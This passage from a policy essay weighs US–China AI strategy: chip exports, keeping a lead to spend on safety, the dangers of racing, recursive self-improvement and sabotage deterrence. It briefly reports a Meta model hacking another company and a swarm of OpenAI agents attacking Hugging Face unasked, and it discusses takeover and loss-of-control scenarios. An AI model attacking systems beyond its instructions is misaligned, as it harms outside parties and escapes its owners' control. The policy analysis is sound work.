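A country that wants the world to use its technology therefore has more direct tools, such as cheap financing, reliable supply and good open-weight models, than speeding up frontier AI. The case for lock-in is strongest for chips, but supporters of faster American AI disagree with each other most about the chip trade.

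### Selling chips to a rival

If technology spreads American influence, that is a reason to sell chips to nearly everyone, including China. Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to write software for Chinese chips, and their money helps fund Nvidia's next product instead of a Chinese competitor's. This is essentially Jensen Huang's argument.

A chip that keeps a Chinese developer on American software can also train that developer's next model. Chip sales therefore help hold China back only if the dependence they create outweighs the computing power they supply. Dependence gives the US government leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and buyers who expect to be cut off have good reason to develop alternatives anyway.

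In the Action Plan, the White House tried to avoid the conflict by proposing to export the full stack to allies while denying advanced compute to adversaries. It proposed using location checks built into chips to detect whether they had ended up in the wrong country, and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. It also suggested tariffs to pressure allies that sell China what American companies may not. Five months later, Trump allowed the sale of H200 chips to China, which fits Huang's argument better than it fits the plan.

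Zuckerberg combines the two approaches differently. He wants to keep the chip controls, which he says have slowed foreign laboratories, but he opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open-weight models. He also wants American open-weight developers to be free to use distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Chinese developers could use the same principle to justify distilling American models, so his policy would limit China's hardware but leave it a cheap way to catch up.

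### The victims of delay

Andreessen made a blunt moral case for speed in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called preventable deaths caused by holding AI back "a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). He is right that delay can kill. If a rule keeps an effective treatment from patients for a year, some of them die because of the rule, even though nobody can identify which ones.

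A writer for Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen the next day, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine and raising the lives that AI could end. The first question overlooks that some proposals to slow frontier development would delay medical progress as a side effect. The second point is harder for Andreessen to answer, because counting the people whom delay would kill but not those whom speed might kill amounts to setting the chance of catastrophe at zero in the welfare formula.

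In his earlier essay, Andreessen argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because, he argues, AI is code that people own and control, and it has no more goals than a toaster does. He also objects that those who warn of catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who wrote critical notes on the essay, also sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complains that Andreessen calls people who worry about this a cult instead of answering them.

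An AI system doesn't have to be alive to do damage that nobody wanted. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. One such incident is far less serious than extinction, but it shows that a company can own a model without controlling it.

Zuckerberg takes the danger more seriously. He proposes giving superintelligence to everyone, so that no person, company or AI system can dominate the rest. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, because defenders could use AI to find and fix weak points in every system.

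The argument works where defence can keep up with attack, as when two good lawyers in a courtroom roughly cancel each other out. But with biological weapons, one attacker might need to succeed only once, while the defenders would have to protect everybody. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for "additional humility" and proposes controlling dangerous materials and developing cures faster.

Zuckerberg's plan has a bigger problem with recursive self-improvement, as he partly recognises. He warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. His solution is to build enough compute that most of it can serve people's own goals. But if such a system ran on 10% of the world's compute and kept the hundredfold gain to itself, it would have about 11 times as much intelligence as everyone else combined. It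 would have to run on less than 1% of the compute for everyone else to outweigh it. Others could still outweigh a larger system if they quickly received the same improvements, but he doesn't explain how to guarantee that, and faster research would leave less time to arrange it.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Many people who want faster AI also distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Andreessen borrows an old idea from economics about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In his view, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and AI executives who want rules that would keep out competitors are the bootleggers. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, as he says they did with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law meant to deal with banks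 that were "too big to fail", after which the largest banks grew even larger. Vance similarly said in Paris in 2025 that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

Compliance does cost small companies more in proportion to their size. A $5 million annual bill would be trivial for Meta but could bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Legislators can avoid much of this by applying the strictest rules only to companies that train the largest models, which few start-ups could afford to do even without regulation. The banking example is also weaker than it looks, because several of the biggest American banks grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, two years before the law passed.

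Self-interest can also lead companies to oppose regulation. Meta is one of the largest incumbents, and Zuckerberg wants fewer restrictions on training data and no policy that slows American releases. Andreessen's suspicion of people who profit from regulation applies equally to anyone who profits from its absence. Andreessen himself says the arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

Zuckerberg warns that delaying American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He wants developers to give the government early access to unfinished models, rather than wait through a fixed review period, and to provide engineers who can help repair weaknesses in critical systems before release. This could provide some protection without delaying releases, although an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has. But he writes that if American laboratories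 got more than a few months ahead, taking more time to deal with new risks might lead to safer solutions.

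## The case for keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Zuckerberg's last point, that a few more months of lead might make American AI safer, is the central idea for people who fear both Chinese power and AI itself. They want the United States to be far enough ahead that its developers have time to be careful. They care more about the size of the lead than the pace of progress, and they see a long lead as a reason to slow down.

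Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up its AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to join than to hold out. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he thinks it works against American security.

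Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from the same year, proposes a similar plan. He expected superintelligence to be decisive in war, so he wanted the United States to build it first, with a large enough lead to give up part of that lead for alignment work at the most dangerous moment. He also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that the United States might lose its lead to China. Anyone who steals a finished model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

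### How a lead buys time

The plan starts with chips, which Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) would decide who leads. In his rough illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Engineering advances like DeepSeek's lower the cost of reaching each level. But other companies soon learn the same techniques, and whoever can afford ten times as much compute is again 20 percentage points ahead.

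He expected AI that is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to need millions of chips. He thought American companies would have them, and China would get them only if export controls failed. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth.

Anthropic has made this argument to Congress. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asked for export limits on certain model weights as well as on compute. Another Anthropic witness, Chhabra (2025), told senators that, of the factors the United States controls, access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important one that could let China catch up.

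Chip controls don't stop every leak. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes a May 2026 Anthropic paper. The paper cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models were still close behind American ones, which Anthropic blamed on smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and distillation through thousands of fake accounts. It wants to close those routes too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because it sells access to the models that it says Chinese developers copy.

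A lead that comes from slowing China is different from one that comes from American speed. For example, suppose American developers could build a dangerously capable system 24 months from now, and Chinese developers could build one six months later. The Americans want to do as much safety work as possible and still release first.

| Invented case | US can build it | China can build it | Lead | Total time for safety work |
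|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Controls delay China | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | 36 months |
| US speeds up, China doesn't | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months | 30 months |
| US speeds up, China follows | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months | 24 months |

Chip controls and faster American progress can both produce a 12-month lead, but only controls delay the deadline for safety work, which is when China builds a comparable system. Faster American progress does give researchers 12 months with the finished system instead of six. That could be valuable if, as Bostrom expects, safety research goes fastest once there is a real system to study. But the gain depends on American developers holding the system back, and it disappears if China speeds up too. So this argument supports denying China chips more directly than it supports faster American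 progress.

A developer with a 12-month lead can pause for six months and still be six months ahead. If its lead is only four months, a rival overtakes it two months before the pause ends. Working at half speed for a year uses up the same six months of lead as stopping for half a year.

This assumes that the rival keeps its normal pace. If the rival gets some of its progress by copying the leader, it will slow down when the leader does. A lead of L months then shrinks to L − kT after a pause of T months, where k is the share of its normal pace that the rival keeps up. If k is one half, a six-month pause reduces the 4-month lead to one month. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that China depends on following American work, so slowing down would shrink the lead less than many people think.

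The time gained from a lead also has to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a bigger lead could lower r, the chance of catastrophe in the welfare formula.

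### Why Amodei doesn't want a balance

Amodei doesn't think two equal powers would restrain each other, as someone who prefers parity to an American lead might hope. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two sides are neck and neck, nothing stops either from pushing on. He also doubted that equality in AI would last, because China could put more of its talent, money and industry into military uses.

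In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": 50 million minds, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working about ten times as fast as people. He worries that a government that controlled these minds could find its enemies' nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, so nuclear weapons might no longer deter it. Only a rival with comparable AI could defend itself, and recursive self-improvement could make the leader hard to catch.

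He would be unhappy even with a stable balance. Governments currently need people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse. With powerful AI, he argues, an authoritarian government wouldn't need their cooperation, and its citizens might never be able to overthrow it. The Chinese Communist Party worries him most, but he also worries about democratic governments and AI companies.

Most of this is about what might happen. Amodei, for example, thinks nuclear deterrence may well survive but is too important to bet on. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

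The argument about time for safety can hold despite those doubts, because it requires only that American leaders would refuse to slow down if China were level or ahead. They might refuse even if their fear of China were exaggerated, in which case a lead would still make caution politically easier.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei's view of American speed changed a great deal between 2024 and late 2026. The entente strategy called for democracies to scale quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", in which denying chips to China for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

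Amodei's next long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), was mainly about how slowly politics moves. He compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the essay as still relying on an alliance of democracies and export controls.

By September, Amodei wanted a real slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, by his account starting roughly that summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

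He also explained why he hadn't wanted to slow down in 2023, when others proposed it. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to prevent those problems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models are much better subjects. He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" for alignment work before models became critically capable, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

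His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

In *Part 2*, published at the end of November, he proposed putting most of this into law, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

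His position on China policy hardly changed. In the September essay, he again backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he supported safety talks with Beijing but wanted to keep the export controls.

He wants a year or two, which is more time than the American lead can provide. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the September essay as saying that this lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Epoch AI puts the lead at seven months on average. To get the rest of the time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, rely on China to slow down when its source of ideas does, or reach an agreement with Beijing.

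Amodei has also changed his mind about what a lead is for. In January 2025 he hoped that recursive self-improvement might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. By September 2026 he wanted developers to pursue that process "very carefully, if at all". The United States can use its lead to start recursive self-improvement before China or to hold back from it, but not both. People who want a lead in order to win and people who want one for safety will therefore disagree about how to use it, even though they agree about export controls.

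### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Many people in Washington want to keep the lead rather than spend it on safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Amodei would use up a lead of about that size. Within a day, Trump rejected the September essay's call to slow down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins", as Laurie Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

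Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, met people in Washington who said that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down. None of them could say clearly how long it had to be, and the policies they favoured suggested that longer was always better. If nobody sets a figure in advance, there will always be a reason to put off slowing down for safety until the lead is slightly longer.

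Anthropic has started to slow its own development. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These delays set back a company in a close contest, but investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Still, six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants, and one company's choice doesn't show that the US government would accept a shorter national lead.

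A law could force companies to spend their lead on safety, if it passed soon enough. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei's earlier plan to begin with transparency rules and add binding ones later. California's fairly light transparency law came nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away. His November proposals are more ambitious, but Congress would still have to pass them.

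### Competitors closer than China

One American company may not be able to use the whole national lead for safety, because its domestic rivals may be closer behind it than China is. Suppose China is 12 months behind Anthropic but OpenAI is only two months behind. Anthropic could stop for six months without losing to China, but OpenAI would overtake it after two. The figures are invented, but the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks those two companies dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch them. Zuckerberg believes a two-month advantage is enormously valuable, so a company might expect to lose a lot by stopping alone.

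Common rules are the obvious answer, since a limit that applies to every American company lets them all slow down without changing places. Amodei has wanted a shared legal framework since at least January. He warns that some of the necessary agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. (Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.)

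Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the current contest for customers and investors is dangerous, but he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that contest and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that keeps companies in their current order does favor the leader, which is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the limit, but not a reason to go without one.

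Anthropic's strategy adds to the problem. The company tries to stay near the front so that its safety practices will influence other companies, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If American companies push each other forward and China follows them, a company that races to influence safety practices also leaves less time for safety work.

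### How China might respond

Chinese leaders could feel threatened by these essays even if they read them accurately. The state-backed Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, and said that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. The newspaper has an obvious interest in ending chip controls, but Amodei did write in 2025 that controls could help America and its allies take "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage".

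Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips in the meantime would only give it a boost. He also says that he wants people in China to enjoy the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that the controls are meant to prevent military dominance.

His first reply deals with only one kind of provocation. China may have wanted its own chips anyway, but denying it chips could also lead it to hurry, take less care or refuse to cooperate on safety. Beijing's push to speed up its developers after the 2023 chip controls was partly such a reaction. If denial makes an accident in China more likely, it offsets some of the safety that Americans gain from extra time, because an AI system that escapes control there could harm people anywhere.

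The United States could also use denial as leverage in negotiations. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. The United States would have to be willing to ease the pressure in return, which is hard to reconcile with the entente's original aim of lasting superiority.

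Amodei expects the buffer from the controls to last a few years at most, because by then China will make enough advanced chips of its own. A government that uses those years only to get further ahead may have little of its lead left when it decides to be careful.

### Counting the months

A country can't sensibly use its lead for safety without knowing roughly how long the lead is. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead refers to, since a country could be ahead in writing software and behind in robots. Developers also keep some models private, so comparing public models can miss the best ones on either side.

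The uncertainty about the size of the American lead is large compared with the pauses under discussion. If the US government trusted Epoch AI's seven-month average and stopped American developers for six months, it would expect to stay a month ahead. If the true lead were four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the United States would fall two months behind.

The government could reduce this danger by slowing down gradually and watching what Chinese developers release, instead of committing to six months at the start. A mistake would then set the US back a month or two, which may be tolerable while AI improves at its usual pace. The same delay would be much more serious if recursive self-improvement were already under way, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

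## The case against racing

The plans Amodei and Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 both depend on the United States, alone or with its allies, getting clearly ahead of its rivals in AI. Critics of racing argue that trying to get ahead would make war, loss of control and tyranny more likely, which are the dangers a lead is supposed to prevent.

Mateusz sets out what someone has to believe to think that the United States should race for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Mateusz's four theses are:

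1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good if the United States were the first to get that advantage, other things being equal.
3. The United States can get it in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing for it is still the best option for the United States after its rivals react.

He doesn't dispute that such an advantage is possible in principle, but doubts that the United States can get it soon. He also points out that an arms race can leave both countries worse off even if one gains power over the other, so a person could accept the first three theses and still reject racing.

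Mateusz does not settle who would benefit from American dominance. He notes that its supporters, when pressed, usually say it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or even for humans in general. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that a moral case for racing, one that counts people everywhere, works only if an American victory would be much better for the world as a whole.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

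*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two of the racers' assumptions and examines what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first country to build it. The second is that governments understand this and care about survival above all. The paper argues that without both assumptions, no government would have a reason to race.

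The first argument against racing is that it could start a war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it stops that power from retaliating. China and Russia would therefore see a nearly finished American superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and would have to act before it was finished. They might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking, was less dangerous than waiting.

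Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be very hard because the project would need enormous data centres and huge amounts of electricity. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, which would require a very close race.

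The plan to use an American lead for safety work would fail in a close race, because there would be no time to spare. A comfortable lead would allow time for that work but would also give China more reason to attack. China could also respond by stealing the finished model, which would erase the lead.

The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous, because the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think it would also be harder to control. For one country to gain a decisive advantage over close rivals, AI would have to improve so fast that the rivals had no time to catch up or intervene. That pace would leave little time to develop safety methods, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

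Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its AI, a few people would hold the power that was meant to protect its democracy. A company or government office that controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, and this would make a coup much easier.

*Against Racing to AGI* argues that AI could cause a catastrophe even if alignment were solved. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and lists five ways AI could cause one. AI with the wrong goals could take over. People could use obedient AI to seize power, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could bring down the institutions that hold societies together, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer controlled anything important. Solving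 alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and new habits, and legislators can't speed up tenfold to match AI.

The same paper observes that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. That knowledge is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the United States might lose the race. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lot of luck. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety once it had won. Two of the three also wrote *Against Racing to AGI*, so the two papers' agreement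 isn't independent support.

These arguments are much stronger against a national crash programme to build superintelligence than against speeding up American AI in general. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which they think need not include such a race. Someone who wants hospitals to use more AI, or the world to buy American chips, doesn't need to assume that AI will defeat China. But that distinction has become harder to maintain. By Amodei's account, AI began speeding up the development of its successors around mid-2026, and this happened in commercial companies, without a national crash programme.

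### Why a government might race anyway

A government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

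The answer can be different for the world as a whole. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, a US decision to hold back would leave a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. On the invented scale used earlier, extinction is worth 0, and a world with American superintelligence under control and a world with no superintelligence are each worth 100. Going ahead is worth 90, so it beats holding back only if Chinese domination is worth less than about 56. If going ahead also brings a 5% chance of a war as bad as extinction, that figure falls to about 31.

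The 20% may depend on what the United States does. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that American racing would make China more likely to race, by convincing Beijing that restraint was impossible or unsafe. Racing could then create the rivalry that was supposed to justify it. But the paper takes no position on what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless. In that case, American racing would add less danger, and holding back would be harder to defend.

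### Whether being first gives lasting power

*Against Racing to AGI* suggests that a decisive advantage may depend more on how far a country's AI is ahead of its rival's than on how capable that AI is. Racers usually imagine that AI above some level of ability gives its owner such an advantage over everyone with weaker AI. If AI improves through many small steps, though, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A superintelligence that could easily defeat today's armed forces might then have no decisive advantage over a rival only seven months behind.

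A rival that has fallen behind could also catch up by stealing the leader's technology. *Against Racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale for security against hackers, on which only the highest level protects against the best-resourced governments. The paper put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and argued that a few months of quick fixes would not get them to level four or five. Companies may improve their security, especially with help from AI, but attackers will have AI too.

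The atomic bomb gave the United States a much longer lead than it has in AI. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept that the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 brought unparalleled influence. But the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. A large lead can therefore bring real power for a time without settling who will be powerful later. AI may not spread in the same way, however, because unlike a bomb, it could help to design its successor.

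### Recursive self-improvement

That difference is why many racers expect recursive self-improvement to make a short lead last.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI progress would keep accelerating without additional human researchers or training compute, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". Full automation of AI research wouldn't be enough, because progress could still slow down if each improvement was harder to find than the last. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion.

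In their basic model, researchers look for more efficient algorithms, meaning ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. Progress accelerates on its own if:

s + u × v > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The elasticity s measures the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which further improvements are discovered, u measures the effect of AI capability on that rate, and v measures the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. The product u × v measures the feedback loop people usually mean by AI improving itself.

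For example, if s is 0.4, u is 0.8 and v is 0.5 (invented figures), the total is 0.8. Improvements continue, but growth slows unless companies add people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, u rises to 1.6 and the total to 1.2, and growth speeds up even with the same people and chips. A moderate improvement in AI's usefulness for research could therefore make growth speed up instead of slowing down.

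Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. They calculated that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared.

At 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would still more than triple research productivity annually. In the model, even this is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration, because so much of the extra productivity goes into overcoming the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the gain per point has been rising, so the paper doesn't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

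Two of the economists called the calibration of their estimate "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Amodei can therefore be right that AI is already speeding up its own development, even if the process cannot yet sustain itself.

Several bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration after it starts. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and models may need more good data than anyone has. AI may also be unable to do some parts of research, such as judging which ideas are promising. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. A country with such AI would score highest on tests of AI research but might be no better at military tasks such as finding submarines.

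Even so, a self-sustaining acceleration could greatly increase the value of a lead. Suppose American developers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their algorithms, six months to double it again and three months for a third doubling. Chinese developers follow the same schedule nine months behind. When the Americans finish their third doubling, the Chinese are finishing their first, so American algorithms are four times as efficient. If every doubling had taken 12 months, a nine-month lead would have made them only about 1.7 times as efficient.

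The Chinese in this example are always nine months behind. If a bottleneck stops the acceleration, they will reach the same point nine months after the Americans. Being first would bring lasting power only if the Americans used those months to do something China couldn't undo, or stopped China from following. Theft could also let China catch up. *Against Racing to AGI* points out that the Americans would have to keep control of their AI throughout, and that they would be most likely to lose control when progress is very fast.

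### Disarming a nuclear power

In that time, the Americans would most need to make China's nuclear weapons useless. Some analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees. He argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they become weapons.

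The time it takes to deploy new weapons supports Fearon's side of the argument. A country can design a weapon on a computer within days, but it still has to build it in large numbers and train people to use it. AI might speed up manufacturing too, and a cyberattack doesn't require a factory. But an attacker would have to disable nearly all of China's nuclear weapons at once, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several American cities.

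Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people are assumed to be unable to conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it is an equally good reason not to stake a national strategy on obtaining superintelligence, since the countries racing to build it can't foresee what it could do either.

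If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the race may have no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, and the United States would have to decide what to do with a smaller advantage. Mateusz doubts the United States would do much with it. The country was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it failed to impose the governments it wanted. It didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s to stop the Soviet Union from catching up in nuclear weapons, or North Korea in the early 2000s. He concludes that racing for a lead in AI is pointless if the United States wouldn't use that lead to hold China back by force.

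A country can use a lead in AI to negotiate better terms, deter an attack, or gain time for safety research, all without using force. Mateusz accepts that a lead could improve the American bargaining position. But these uses would give the United States much less than permanent dominance would, so they justify much less risk.

### Sabotage and preventive war

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which the threat of sabotage deters countries from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. As Mateusz quotes them, rivals would meet any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. They might start with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every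 government expects this, none of them gains by trying to build superintelligence alone. Schmidt had led the commission that warned of American unpreparedness in 2021, and Wang had told Trump in a paid advertisement that America must win the AI war. Fear of a race therefore isn't confined to people who want less American power.

Sabotage might not work well enough to stop anyone. Mateusz points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. It took years to prepare, and China has more and better-trained engineers than Iran. *Against Racing to AGI* adds that developers will improve their security and use AI to fix weaknesses in their own systems. If governments can no longer do serious damage secretly, they will have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and firing missiles at it.

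Sabotage also can't stop progress for good. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Until then, the arrangement depends on each government correctly guessing what the other fears and where it trains its best models. One of them could bomb an ordinary data centre because it wrongly thought a superintelligence was inside.

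Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many policymakers, and an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying the other side's AI programme. Citing a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the researchers also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Training an AI model looks much less like preparation for war than moving missiles to Cuba did.

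But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over those missiles. They think a preventive attack would be most likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. A government already close to war over Taiwan might see destroying its rival's chip supply as another reason to fight.

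A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. Governments can count each other's missiles and planes, but they can't count AI the same way, and tests of it are unreliable. Both sides in a crisis might therefore expect to win, and one might not know that hackers had already got into its systems. If AI speeds up warfare, leaders would also have less time to discover such mistakes, and a country losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions.

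These dangers don't depend on anyone believing in superintelligence, so they seem more likely than a deliberate attack on a data centre to cause a war in the near future. They also come from putting AI into weapons and military planning, which governments could limit while continuing to improve civilian models.

In her 2025 chapter "Racing toward clarity", the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among several writers for the possibility that AI could reduce the misjudgements that lead to war. AI might be less prone than people to making bad decisions out of fear or anger. It could also give governments better information and help them check that others were keeping arms agreements. A supporter of speed could add that the uncertain period before such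 AI arrives is the most dangerous, so it is best to get through it quickly.

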